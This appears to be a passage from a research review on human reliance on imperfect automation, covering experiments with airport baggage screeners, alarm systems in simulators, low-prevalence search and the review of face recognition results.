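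The students underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average they believed the 91% accurate aid was right about 71% of the time and the 72% accurate aid about 62% of the time. People who notice every error may remember the errors better than the many correct answers. If screeners do the same, they will underrate a good detector more than a mediocre one.

### Screeners who dismissed true alarms

David Huegli and his colleagues in Switzerland have run three experiments with working screeners. In each, a simulated detector drew red frames around possible explosives, and the screeners decided whether to reject the bag. The first experiment, published in 2020 and summarized by Huegli in CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), had 122 participants. Its targets included complete bombs, which contain a battery, trigger, detonator and wires, and bare explosives without those parts, which often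 look like a harmless lump of organic material. An attacker could carry bare explosives through the checkpoint and add the other parts afterwards.

The screeners worked with one of three detectors:

| Simulated detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | PPV | Alarms accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical multi-view machine | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Machine with a higher threshold | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
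| Typical machine, active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

With the first detector, screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, which CASRA calls a strong cry-wolf effect. This detector raised four times as many false alarms as the other two, but screeners cleared most of them and so rejected about as many harmless bags as with the other detectors. For an airport worried about queues, this is the main advantage of letting screeners decide.

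CASRA also points out that screeners accepted about the same share of alarms as the PPV. This is consistent with probability matching, but also with perfect screening, in which screeners accept every true alarm and no false ones. Screeners who behave the same way at every PPV will still accept a larger share of alarms when more of them are true. For example, screeners who always accept 70% of true alarms and 10% of false ones will accept 28% of all alarms when the PPV is 30%, and 40% when it is 50%. More than half of the difference in the table could therefore arise even if screeners' behaviour did not change. The dismissed true alarms are better evidence of a problem than the overall compliance rates.

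*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) reports the second experiment, in which every target was inside an electronic device, such as a laptop, a speakerphone or a kettle. The analysis covers 98 screeners, who each saw 384 images, 16 of them with a bomb. The detector flagged 12 of the bombs and 34 harmless images, which gives a PPV of 26%. Two groups had the detector; one saw the devices in separate trays and the other saw them packed inside bags. A third group saw the devices in trays without the detector.

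Screeners dismissed 42% of the true alarms when the devices were in trays and 54% when they were in bags. They accepted 13% of the false alarms for trays and 8% for bags. Of all the bombs, including those the detector missed, screeners and detector together found about 54% when the devices were in trays and 39% when they were in bags. The detector alone would have found 75%. Screeners in the tray condition still found more bombs than the group without a detector.

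Signal detection theory roughly explains the errors. For images with a red frame, the group averages imply a *d'* of about 1.3 in both conditions, and a criterion *c* of 0.46 for trays and 0.75 for bags. This suggests that screeners could tell true alarms from false ones about equally well in both conditions, but wanted more evidence before rejecting a crowded bag. The estimate is tentative because it uses group averages, and the difference in accepted false alarms was not statistically significant.

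By the same calculation, the screeners adjusted little to the detector. They required evidence only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as strong without an alert as with one, while the ideal ratio for a detector with these hit and false alarm rates is about 30. This is an extreme case of the "sluggish beta" that Meyer and Kuchar describe. The screeners seem to have relied mainly on what they could see for themselves and treated a red frame as a minor hint.

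Dismissals are not necessarily evidence of distrust learned from earlier false alarms. A screener who sees nothing wrong with a laptop may clear it even on the first alarm of the day. To show that false alarms caused the dismissals, researchers would have to test equally skilled screeners on the same bombs, using detectors with different positive predictive values, and report the results for true alarms separately.

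### Miscues

The third experiment concerned alarms in the wrong place. In 2025, Huegli and colleagues analysed 99 screeners who each searched 534 images, including 64 with complete bombs, 32 with guns and 32 with knives. The detector raised 80 alarms, of which 48 correctly marked a bomb, so its PPV was 60%. The groups differed only in where the 32 wrong alarms fell:

| Group | Harmless bags | Bags with a gun | Bags with a knife |
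|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 8 |

Screeners in the two groups with miscues found fewer knives, a difference Huegli and colleagues put at about eight percentage points. The effect on guns, which are larger and easier to recognize, was weaker and less consistent. Screeners may have stopped searching once they had dealt with the red frame, although they spent no less time on these images. Without eye tracking, the study cannot show whether they failed to look at the knife or looked at it without recognizing it.

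The average probably understates how much misplaced frames reduced detection in the affected images. In the miscues-only group, half of the knives were in images with a misplaced frame. If those images account for the whole loss, screeners found about 16 percentage points fewer of the knives in them. In an earlier student experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan, cited by Huegli and colleagues, participants missed most of the knives when the frame was misplaced. That experiment used grey images, but weapons are easier to see in modern X-ray images because of their colours.

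The group with both kinds of error had half as many miscues as the miscues-only group but found no more knives. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners in the miscues-only group learned to use the errors, because a frame around something harmless always meant that the bag held a gun or a knife. In the group with both kinds of error, the bag might hold neither, as would usually be the case at an airport.

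In the miscues-only group, all 80 flagged bags contained something prohibited, so rejecting them all would have caused no needless searches. This is one reason Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every flagged bag to a second check.

### Why the screener experiments differ

In the 2025 experiment, the screeners handled true alarms well. They found 90 to 93% of the bombs, depending on the group. The detector had flagged three quarters of the bombs, so even if the screeners found every bomb it missed, they must have accepted at least 87% of the true alarms. A similar calculation gives a minimum acceptance rate for true alarms on complete bombs in the 2020 experiment, where screeners found at least 79% of those bombs with each detector.

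| Experiment | Explosives | PPV | True alarms dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASRA, typical machine | Bare explosives | 30% | About half |
| CASRA, typical machine | Complete bombs | 30% | At most 24% |
| Huegli and colleagues (2022) | Bombs in devices, in trays | 26% | 42% |
| Huegli and colleagues (2022) | Bombs in devices, in bags | 26% | 54% |
| Huegli and colleagues (2025) | Complete bombs | 60% | At most 13% |

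The PPV may well explain the difference. Screeners dismissed many true alarms when about 30% of alarms were correct, but few when 60% were. This matches the student experiments, in which behaviour changed sharply between PPVs of 50% and 70%.

But the explosives differed too, and the table suggests that this mattered at least as much. Screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives and at most a quarter of those on complete bombs, even though the detector and the PPV (30%) were the same. In the 2022 experiment, screeners dismissed 12 percentage points more true alarms when the devices were inside bags, although the PPV was 26% in both conditions.

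Raising the PPV from 30% to 60% may make little difference for complete bombs, since the figures in the table are only upper limits. A low PPV probably does most harm when the image gives the screener little to go on. The detector's record hardly matters if the screener can see wires and a detonator, but if all they can see is a lump that might be cheese, the decision depends on how often such alarms are right. None of the three experiments tested this directly, which would require showing screeners difficult explosives at both a low and a high PPV and reporting how many true alarms they dismissed at each.

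Screeners were most willing to follow the alarm when they least needed it. This is unfortunate for airports, because detectors are most useful for explosives that people cannot recognize.

### Trust ratings

Several of these experiments also measured trust with questionnaire items such as "The system is reliable", and the answers hardly varied. In a 2025 experiment, screeners rated the detector at about 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, whether its errors were false alarms, miscues or both. The students in Chavaillaz and colleagues' experiment noticed which aid was better, complying with 82% of the alarms from the aid with 91% accuracy and 67% of those from the aid with 72% accuracy, but they gave the two similar trust ratings.

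In 2022, Huegli and colleagues compared 59 screeners' reported trust in a detector with their behaviour. Those who reported more trust were not significantly more likely to accept alarms or to clear bags that set off no alarm. With so few participants, the study could have missed a weak link. Still, an airport cannot rely on surveys of screeners' trust in a detector to learn whether they are dismissing true alarms.

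The 2025 result is also a limited test of false alarms. The number of alarms on harmless bags ranged from none to 32 across groups, and this did not change trust or the rate at which screeners rejected harmless bags. But the PPV for explosives was 60% in every group, so Meyer's model gives no reason to expect a difference in compliance.

### From the simulator to the checkpoint

Targets were much more common in all these experiments than at a checkpoint, because researchers need enough of them to calculate a hit rate. In the 2025 experiment, 24% of the images contained a prohibited item and 12% contained a bomb. At a prevalence of 1.5%, which is closer to what screeners see at work, that experiment's detector would have a PPV of about 14% instead of 60%, and the typical machine from the 2020 experiment would have a PPV of about 6%. Alarms at work are therefore correct less often than in any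 of these tests. If a low PPV leads screeners to dismiss true alarms, the experiments may underestimate how often this happens.

The screeners also had little time to grow tired of false alarms. The 2022 and 2025 sessions lasted 60 and 90 minutes, with a ten-minute break, and each screener saw at most a few dozen false alarms in the main test. The researchers told them the detector's hit and false alarm rates beforehand and gave feedback during practice. A screener with years of experience may have learned to recognize the usual causes of false alarms, which would help, or may have stopped taking alarms seriously. Experiments this short cannot show which is more common.

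The experiments also had no real stakes. In the simulator, rejecting a bag took one or two clicks and delayed no passenger, and missing a bomb harmed nobody. Wiczorek and Meyer changed their students' behaviour merely by telling them they were looking for cancer, so real stakes could well change how screeners behave, but the experiments give no way to predict by how much.

The three screener experiments are also not fully independent of one another. Schwaninger co-wrote all three and chairs CASRA, which supplied the images and the simulator for the 2025 study. The 2022 and 2025 studies each tested volunteers or staff from a single airport. Replications by other groups, with other simulators and at other airports, would make the size of the effects more certain.

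## Experiments on missed detections and rare threats

When a detector misses a bomb, the screener sees an X-ray image without a red frame. Whether the screener finds the bomb then depends on how carefully they search unmarked images. In Huegli and colleagues' 2022 experiment with bombs in electronic devices, the detector failed to mark four of the 16 bombs. The published averages imply that screeners found these unmarked bombs about 40% of the time when the devices were in trays and about 20% when they were in bags. Screeners found marked bombs more often, but a frame also shows where to look, so this gap does not prove that they searched less carefully when there was no frame.

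### Alarm systems that miss faults

Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, tested whether people rely too much on the absence of a warning. They put 65 students in a simple flight simulator, where the students kept a drifting cursor on target with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks and watched four engine gauges. In each of three ten-minute blocks, the gauges showed 16 faults, and the students had ten seconds to respond to each. Four groups saw a red on-screen warning for 11, 12, 14 or 15 of the 16 faults, depending on the group, and had no false alarms. A fifth group had no warnings. The researchers told the students with warnings only that the system was not perfectly reliable.

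Students without warnings detected 73% of the faults. The other groups detected between 91% and 96%, with no statistically significant differences among them. Students made up for a poor alarm system by watching the gauges themselves. Eye tracking showed that the group whose system missed the most faults looked at the gauges more with each block, until they looked at them as much as the students without warnings did. The groups with the two best systems looked at them least.

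The extra checking seems to have made the students worse at the joystick task. Students with the worst alarm system began with the smallest tracking error (118 on the experiment's scale, compared with 132 for students without warnings), but their error rose to 127 while every other group improved. All five groups finished at about the same level. With only 13 students in each group, the early lead may have been partly luck, which would also explain some of the decline.

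The overall detection rates do not show how students did when no warning appeared. If they responded to every warning they received, the averages imply the following:

| Faults with a warning | Faults without a warning | All faults detected | Faults without a warning detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | 16 | 73% | 73% |
| 11 of 16 | 5 | 91% | 70% |
| 12 of 16 | 4 | 92% | 70% |
| 14 of 16 | 2 | 93% | 46% |
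| 15 of 16 | 1 | 96% | 33% |

On these figures, students with the best system overlooked two thirds of the faults it missed. The estimate is fragile because that group had only 39 such faults in total. If the students also failed to respond to 2% of the warnings, they would have caught 63% of the faults the system missed, rather than 33%.

In an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, which Onnasch and colleagues summarize, participants monitored aircraft displays in three sessions of about 100 minutes, with alarm systems that were 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable. Participants detected fewer of the system's misses, and responded to them more slowly, when the system was more reliable. Experience with the system did not help. Psychologists call this complacency, meaning that people stop checking a system because it has nearly always been right. Several other experiments found that people adjusted their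 checking to the system's reliability almost ideally, so complacency is a risk with accurate systems but does not always occur.

Complacency is also a poor reason to prefer a less accurate detector. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined 22 studies and found that people and automation together performed better as the automation became more reliable. Below about 70% reliability, people did worse than with no automation. Even so, the 69% reliable system helped the students in Onnasch's study detect faults, perhaps because it never raised a false alarm.

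Nobody told the students about the misses, but they could discover them by looking at the gauges. Screeners rarely get a chance to discover misses. The students' average estimates of reliability were fairly accurate, at 67% for the worst system and 87% for the best, which was actually 94% reliable.

### Misses and false alarms in simulated drone flights

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) used eye tracking to compare the effects of misses and false alarms. Thirty-nine student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for small camouflaged targets and monitored gauges for ten system failures. One group had no alerts and another had perfect alerts. A third had a system that made three false alarms and one miss, and a fourth had a system that made three misses and one false alarm. The pilots knew which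 kind of error to expect.

| Measure | No alerts | Perfect alerts | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time on the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Ground targets found, low workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| System failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

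Pilots whose system erred mostly by missing failures looked at the gauges more than pilots who had no alerts. They also found fewer ground targets, although the difference was not statistically significant. But under high workload, they detected far fewer failures than pilots without alerts. When an alert sounded, they looked at the gauges almost at once. Pilots whose system erred mostly by giving false alarms took about 16 seconds to look, and then took about seven seconds longer to respond than pilots with perfect alerts.

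These results largely fit Meyer's model, in which misses reduce reliance and false alarms reduce compliance. But the pilots with many false alarms looked at the gauges about twice as much as those with perfect alerts, although their system missed only one failure. This gives some support to Dixon and colleagues' claim that false alarms also make people trust a system less when it is silent. The evidence is weak, because each group had about ten pilots and several comparisons did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Dixon also worked on this experiment, so it is not an independent test of the claim.

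### The prevalence effect

In Onnasch and colleagues' simulator, a fault occurred about every 40 seconds, but real threats are much rarer. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without an automated aid. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two co-authors asked volunteers to find tools among other objects on a noisy background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one image in 100 did. In 2007, Wolfe's group repeated the test with realistic X-ray images of baggage. Volunteers missed 20% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 46% when one in 50 did.

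Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested US screening officers who had just finished their training. According to Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, prohibited items were rare in the first three sets of images, common in the fourth and rare again in the last. Officers were better at finding them in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the last. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since the fourth set came late in the test.

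Experienced screeners show the effect too. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023), 71 professional screeners searched images for guns, knives and bombs. They found a smaller share of the threats when one image in eight contained a threat than when half did, and they also raised fewer false alarms.

The best evidence from real work comes from medicine. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases in one session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in the later session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss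 rate of up to 30% from this study. Radiologists may also have been more careful in the later session because it was a test.

Judith Gelernter of Carnegie Mellon University found a similar pattern with security video (FMLink, *Carnegie Mellon*, 2013). After half an hour of training, 108 people watched four camera views for two hours. They spent most of the time counting and classifying hats, but also had to click the mouse to summon police if they saw a threat. One group of 36 had two threats in its video, another had nine and the third had 25. People missed about 45% of the threats when there were two and 25% when there were 25. Most of the missed threats were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife. The 45% figure is based on only 72 chances to spot a threat, and it could be too high if that group's two threats were harder to notice than average.

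Not every experiment finds a prevalence effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that even novices missed rare lesions no more often than common ones, and suggests that the task may have been too easy. Gelernter's participants missed obvious threats, but they were occupied with a task involving hats. Rarity may therefore matter most when the target is hard to see or the observer has other work.

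### Why people miss rare targets

The main cause seems to be a stricter response criterion, which leads people to find fewer targets but also raise fewer false alarms. *How one block of trials influences the next* describes the effect as "largely, but not entirely" a criterion shift.

Some shift in the criterion is sensible, because the formula for the ideal criterion *β* implies that an observer should demand evidence 49 times as strong when prevalence falls from 50% to 2%, if the consequences of errors stay the same. The shift is dangerous if screeners respond to how rarely they see threats but give too little weight to the harm a miss would cause.

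The usual measure of sensitivity, *d'*, can be misleading here. It assumes that the evidence varies as much among dangerous bags as among harmless ones. Buser recommends a measure that allows the two to differ:

*d*ₐ = √[2 / (1 + *s*²)] × [*z*(*H*) − *s* × *z*(*F*)]

Here *s* is the spread of the evidence among harmless bags divided by its spread among dangerous ones. Buser estimated it at 0.65. Suppose screeners find 80% of threats and stop 20% of harmless bags when threats are common, but find 54% and stop 2.4% when threats are rare. Their *d'* would rise from 1.7 to 2.1, suggesting that they distinguish dangerous bags from harmless ones better when threats are rare. Their *d*ₐ would stay at about 1.6, suggesting that their sensitivity does not change. Buser argues that constant sensitivity is more plausible, but she estimated *s* by comparing the same two levels of prevalence, so her data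 do not independently prove it.

People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer of the objects in each image. Eye tracking is better evidence of early stopping than error rates are, because someone who examines fewer objects will miss more threats and raise fewer false alarms, as would someone who applies a stricter criterion for calling an object a threat.

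Fleck (2007) offered a simpler explanation, that many misses are slips. People who are used to pressing the "no target" key press it too quickly, even though they have seen the target. They can catch the mistake if allowed to correct their last answer. But making people slow down did not help in Wolfe's 2007 baggage experiments, and later work found that people still missed rare targets more often than common ones, even when they could correct their answers. Slips may account for many errors in easy searches, but they do not explain most misses in X-ray images.

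Experience affects how readily screeners report a threat more than instructions do. Buser told her screeners how common the threats would be, but they still took about 20 minutes to adjust. In another experiment, people seemed to judge prevalence from roughly the last 48 images. Reminding screeners that threats exist is therefore unlikely to have much effect if they keep seeing harmless bags.

Long sessions seem to harm detection less than one might expect. Buser's screeners kept up their sensitivity for an hour, with or without breaks. She also analysed more than 6,000 test images from a four-month trial in which airport screeners could work for up to an hour at a time. Their hit rate fell during a session only when they had to inspect many images per minute.

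### Rare threats and accurate detectors

An automated detector makes threats rarer among the images it passes. In the 1,000-bag example, 3% of all bags contain a test item, but only 0.7% of the bags without alarms do. If the detector's hit rate rose from 80% to 95%, that share would fall to 0.17%. Screeners would then see a test item in only about one in 600 images without alarms, so they would get almost no practice at finding items the detector missed.

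Both the prevalence effect and complacency should then reduce the share of those misses that the screener catches. The better detector could still be the safer choice. If screeners accepted every true alarm and caught 70% of the first detector's misses but only 33% of the second's, the rates estimated from Onnasch's students, they would find 94% of all test items with the first detector and 97% with the second.

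It is hard to tell how much each effect contributes. When Onnasch and colleagues made their alarm system more reliable, they also made faults without a warning rarer. Huegli and colleagues showed every group the same number of bombs in their 2022 and 2025 experiments, so they did not test how prevalence changes a screener's use of a detector. To separate the two effects, researchers could keep the number of unmarked threats constant and vary how many other threats the detector marks. If screeners missed more of the unmarked threats as the detector marked more of the others, that would point to complacency.

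### Threat image projection

Airports use TIP partly to counter the prevalence effect. It works as follows:

1. The software takes a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item from a library of X-ray images and adds it to the image of a passenger's bag.
2. The screener decides whether the bag contains a threat, without knowing that the item is fictional.
3. A message then tells the screener that this was a test and whether they found the item.
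4. The system records the answer, and the airport calculates each screener's hit rate, typically every six months.

Buser reports that airports add these items to about 1 to 4% of images. The European airport whose records she studied added them to 2.9%, in line with CASRA's estimate. Adding them raises prevalence well above its usual level of almost zero, but Wolfe's volunteers missed nearly half of the targets at a prevalence of 2%. If screeners judge prevalence from the last 48 images, then at a rate of 2.9% about a quarter of those 48-image runs will contain no TIP image.

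Laboratory studies give some reason to expect TIP to help. In 2007, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect, such as having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked, inserting short bursts of images with many targets and telling people whether their answers were right. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* explains that these bursts made people more willing to report targets, even after targets became rare again. But false alarms also increased. Madhavan (2013) also objected that the training and the later test used the same targets, whereas a screener must recognize items that never appeared in training. TIP scatters single images through the day instead of showing them in bursts.

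The evidence that TIP measures screeners' skill is stronger than the evidence that it improves that skill. Buser analysed four years of records from the European airport, covering 1.2 million TIP images and 1,194 covert tests, in which testers carried real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher TIP scores were more likely to find the items in covert tests. This does not show that TIP made them better, since skilled screeners would do well on both.

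TIP scores can also overstate how well screeners detect real items. Screeners found 79.5% of the items in covert tests, less than their hit rate on TIP images. Riz à Porta and colleagues, whom Buser cites, found that about a third of TIP images looked unrealistic, so screeners may sometimes recognize the editing instead of the threat. Average TIP scores at the airport rose over the four years, but that may be because screeners came to recognize the images in the library. Buser suggests replacing some of the images regularly, for example 10% a year.

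A direct test would compare covert test results from similar checkpoints with and without TIP. The closest medical comparison is *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, which found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. Two readers are a demanding standard, though, and test cases might still help someone who works alone. At checkpoints with automated detectors, TIP can give screeners practice catching threats the detector misses only if some fictional items appear without a red frame.

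## Experiments on reviewing face recognition results

At an automated passport gate, an officer sees the result of each face check on a screen and can overrule it. A false positive is a "match" between two different people, which lets an impostor through. A false negative is a "no match" for the passport's rightful owner, who then has to wait for an officer. In experiments on these one-to-one checks, volunteers see two photographs beside a label with the computer's answer, and researchers count how often the label changes the volunteers' answers.

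Comparing unfamiliar faces is hard even without a label from a face recognition system. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) gives the usual error rate as 10 to 20% for good photographs and above 30% for more realistic ones. It cites a test in which passport officers did no better on average than untrained people, though individual officers' scores ranged from 57% to 95%.

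### Labels beside pairs of faces

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, ran three experiments at the University of Kent, each with 30 undergraduates who took part for course credit or a small fee. Each student judged 210 pairs of faces, of which only 15 showed two different people. A coloured label under each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". It was right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and unresolved for 20%. The researchers told one group to ignore the labels. They told another group to check each pair carefully, because some labels would be wrong. The table gives the share of correct answers:

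| Instruction | Pair shows | Label right | Label unresolved | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check the labels | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check the labels | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Students could not ignore the computer's labels even when they tried. Those who set out to check them missed about half of the impostors labelled "same".

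A third group saw no wrong labels in the first 140 pairs, and for the first 70 they received feedback after each answer on whether it was right. The last 70 pairs included some wrong labels. With wrong labels, accuracy was 25 percentage points lower than with right labels when the pair showed the same person, and 39 points lower when it showed different people. The 39-point drop is uncertain because each student saw only one pair of different people with a wrong label, which makes 30 answers in all.

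Fysh and Bindemann attribute the larger drop to greater trust in the labels. But the feedback also taught these students that nearly every pair showed the same person. Even when the label read "unresolved", they spotted only 40% of the impostors, compared with 63% and 69% in the other groups. The prevalence effect therefore probably explains part of their poor performance.

A label that is usually right deserves some weight, so accepting some wrong labels does not prove automation bias. When the unresolved pairs are excluded, the labels were right three times as often as they were wrong. An ideal student would therefore have required evidence nine times as strong to answer "same" when the label read "different" as when it read "same". Judging from the published averages, the students who checked the labels required evidence only about 1.8 times as strong. Some wrong labels misled them, but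 overall they gave the labels too little weight.

### A shifted criterion or lost attention

Fysh and Bindemann suggested that labels might draw attention away from the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this against the other account of automation bias, that labels shift the criterion for answering "same". Their 376 paid volunteers had come to a test facility in Maryland to try out biometric equipment. The researchers excluded 33 who misjudged pairs of celebrities. The rest rated 12 difficult pairs on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. One group saw no labels, another saw labels supposedly from a computer, and a third saw labels supposedly from a person. Each pair was labelled "same" for half of the volunteers in the labelled groups and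 "different" for the other half, so the labels were right half the time.

| Label | Matching pairs judged "same" | Non-matching pairs judged "same" | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

Volunteers answered "same" more often when the label read "same", whether or not the faces matched. The criterion *c* shifted, but the differences in sensitivity (*d'*) were within the margin of error. A second sensitivity measure, which uses the whole rating scale, also hardly changed. The labels therefore affected how readily people declared a match, but had little or no effect on how well they told faces apart.

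Near the middle of the scale, the shift was as large as a full step, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain this is the same person". The average rating moved less, by 0.39 of a step, because the labels had little effect on some of the pairs. The labels carried no information, so the right response was to ignore them, which makes this clearer evidence of bias than the Kent experiments provide. But Howard and colleagues did not tell the volunteers how accurate the labels were, and the volunteers could reasonably have assumed that they were informative.

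Labels changed the rate of false positives by about the same amount whether they came from a computer (8.7 percentage points) or a person (8.3 points). Yet 18% of the volunteers asked about human judges said they did not trust a human to identify a person, while only 8% of those asked about computers said they did not trust a computer to do so. The term "automation bias" may therefore be too narrow for face matching, since a colleague's earlier answer may sway an officer just as much as a computer's.

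The averages from Kent mostly fit the same explanation. Among students who checked the labels, *d'* was about 0.99 when the label read "same" and 0.94 when it read "different", while *c* moved from −0.54 to 0.06. Their *d'* was slightly higher for unresolved pairs, at 1.14, which could reflect a small loss of attention on the other pairs. Students who ignored the labels did not show this gap. These estimates are rough because each student saw so few impostors.

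Howard's volunteers had no time limit and no other task, so they had little reason to stop looking. Officers may have more reason, since one officer may supervise up to seven gates at once, according to Fysh and Bindemann. In the alarm experiments, a heavy workload led students to stop checking, and the same could happen at passport gates.

### Overruling a better algorithm

The labels in these experiments were wrong far more often than a modern face recognition algorithm would be. Carragher and Hancock therefore ran five experiments in which most of the simulated algorithms were right at least 90% of the time. They recruited and paid 608 volunteers online in the UK. Each volunteer first judged, without help, whether the two faces in each of 84 pairs belonged to the same person. They then judged another 84 pairs with the line "Computer says: same" or "Computer says: different" under the question,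 except for control groups, which continued without help. Half of the pairs showed two different people.

The computer's answers came from a real algorithm that had classified all 168 pairs correctly. To create errors, the researchers usually reversed its answers on the pairs closest to its threshold. In one experiment they chose the pairs that people had found easiest or hardest. The results for the accurate algorithms were:

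| Condition | Algorithm alone | People alone | People with algorithm | Coin toss when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy known | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy known, similarity score shown | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% | 86.9% |
| Accuracy known | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy not known | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| Wrong on easy pairs | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
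| Wrong on hard pairs | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% | 83.5% |

The algorithm improved people's accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points, but every group was less accurate than the algorithm alone. In the first row, people made about 14 errors in 84 pairs, while the algorithm made two. At least 12 of the 14 errors must have come from overruling a correct answer, even though the volunteers knew that the algorithm was right 97.6% of the time. The algorithm's wrong answers also misled them. On those pairs, their accuracy was 15 percentage points lower for different people and 5 points lower for the same person than that of volunteers who had no help. These two figures come from only four pairs of faces.

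Neither the similarity score nor knowledge of the algorithm's accuracy made a significant difference. This suggests that giving reviewers more information about the algorithm may not solve the problem.

The last column of the table shows how accurate people would have been if they had tossed a coin every time they disagreed with the algorithm. This is the average of the people's accuracy alone and the algorithm's accuracy alone. The volunteers did about as well or slightly worse. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same data with statistical models and found that people used the algorithm very inefficiently, performing closest to the least efficient models tested.

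Carragher and Hancock also tested an algorithm that was right for only 54.8% of the pairs. It did not reduce people's accuracy, even when they knew only that it would be right on "most" pairs. Carragher and Hancock take this as a sign that people can gauge an algorithm's accuracy as they use it.

But people might have given the good and the bad algorithm the same weight. Suppose they always moved their criterion by 0.33 towards the computer's answer. This would raise their accuracy from 77% to 84% with the 92.9% algorithm and leave it at 74% with the 54.8% algorithm, because the bad algorithm's right and wrong answers nearly cancel out. Both results match the experiment. By this calculation, the ideal shift would have been about five times 0.33 for the good algorithm and less than half of 0.33 for the bad one.

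By the same calculation, the ideal shift would have brought these volunteers to just over 93%, barely above the 92.9% the algorithm gets on its own. A person who is right about three quarters of the time can rarely correct such an algorithm and can easily make its results worse.

### Errors that should be obvious

People are often kept in the process because algorithms sometimes make mistakes that anyone could see. Carragher and Hancock tested this reasoning with an algorithm that was wrong only on easy pairs, which at least 89% of unaided volunteers had judged correctly. People judged the easy pairs less accurately when the algorithm's answer was wrong, and their *d'* of 2.27 remained below the algorithm's 2.62, although the researchers had expected them to catch these errors and outperform it.

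Seeing a wrong answer lowered people's accuracy more on hard pairs than on easy ones. This is further evidence that people had shifted their criterion for calling two faces a match, which mainly causes errors in doubtful cases. If they had instead accepted some answers without looking at the faces, accuracy would have fallen most on the easy pairs, where it was highest to begin with.

Correct answers from the computer also helped most on the hardest pairs. People seem to rely on the computer when they are unsure, which is sensible if it is more accurate than they are on those pairs, but dangerous if the same faces are difficult for both. Carragher and Hancock found a fairly strong correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for the computer on pairs of the same person (0.56), and a weaker one on pairs of different people (0.27).

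### Trust in the algorithm

Baggage screeners' reported trust in their detector was a poor indicator of how they used it. Reported trust was a somewhat better indicator in a 2024 face-matching experiment by the Stirling and Adelaide group that ran the five earlier ones. In it, 160 paid online volunteers in the US judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with an algorithm they knew was 95% accurate. Their accuracy rose from 82% alone to 91% with the algorithm, which was again below the algorithm's own accuracy.

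Before using the algorithm, 130 of the volunteers said that they trusted it to help them. Their median improvement was 10 percentage points, compared with about 6 points for the 30 who did not trust it. But those who trusted it were worse at catching its errors. Of the two wrong answers each volunteer saw, those who trusted the algorithm corrected 1.06 on average, and the others corrected 1.33. Without the algorithm's answer, both groups had judged about 1.55 out of two such pairs correctly. The difference in corrections is only just statistically significant, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

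Fifteen volunteers got all 40 pairs right with the algorithm's help, accepting its correct answers and correcting both its errors. Some may have been lucky, since 40 pairs is a short test. Those who matched or beat the algorithm had averaged 86% without its help, compared with 79% for the rest. People who trusted automation more also tended to score higher with the algorithm's help. These results suggest that agencies should select reviewers for their skill at matching faces, and that encouraging everyone to trust the algorithm would make some of its errors harder to catch.

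Only 12 of the 160 volunteers expected to improve on the algorithm's accuracy. On average, they predicted that they would score 81.5% with its help, although they could have scored 95% by copying its answers. Many people apparently overrule the algorithm's correct answers despite expecting to make this mistake.

### Rare impostors

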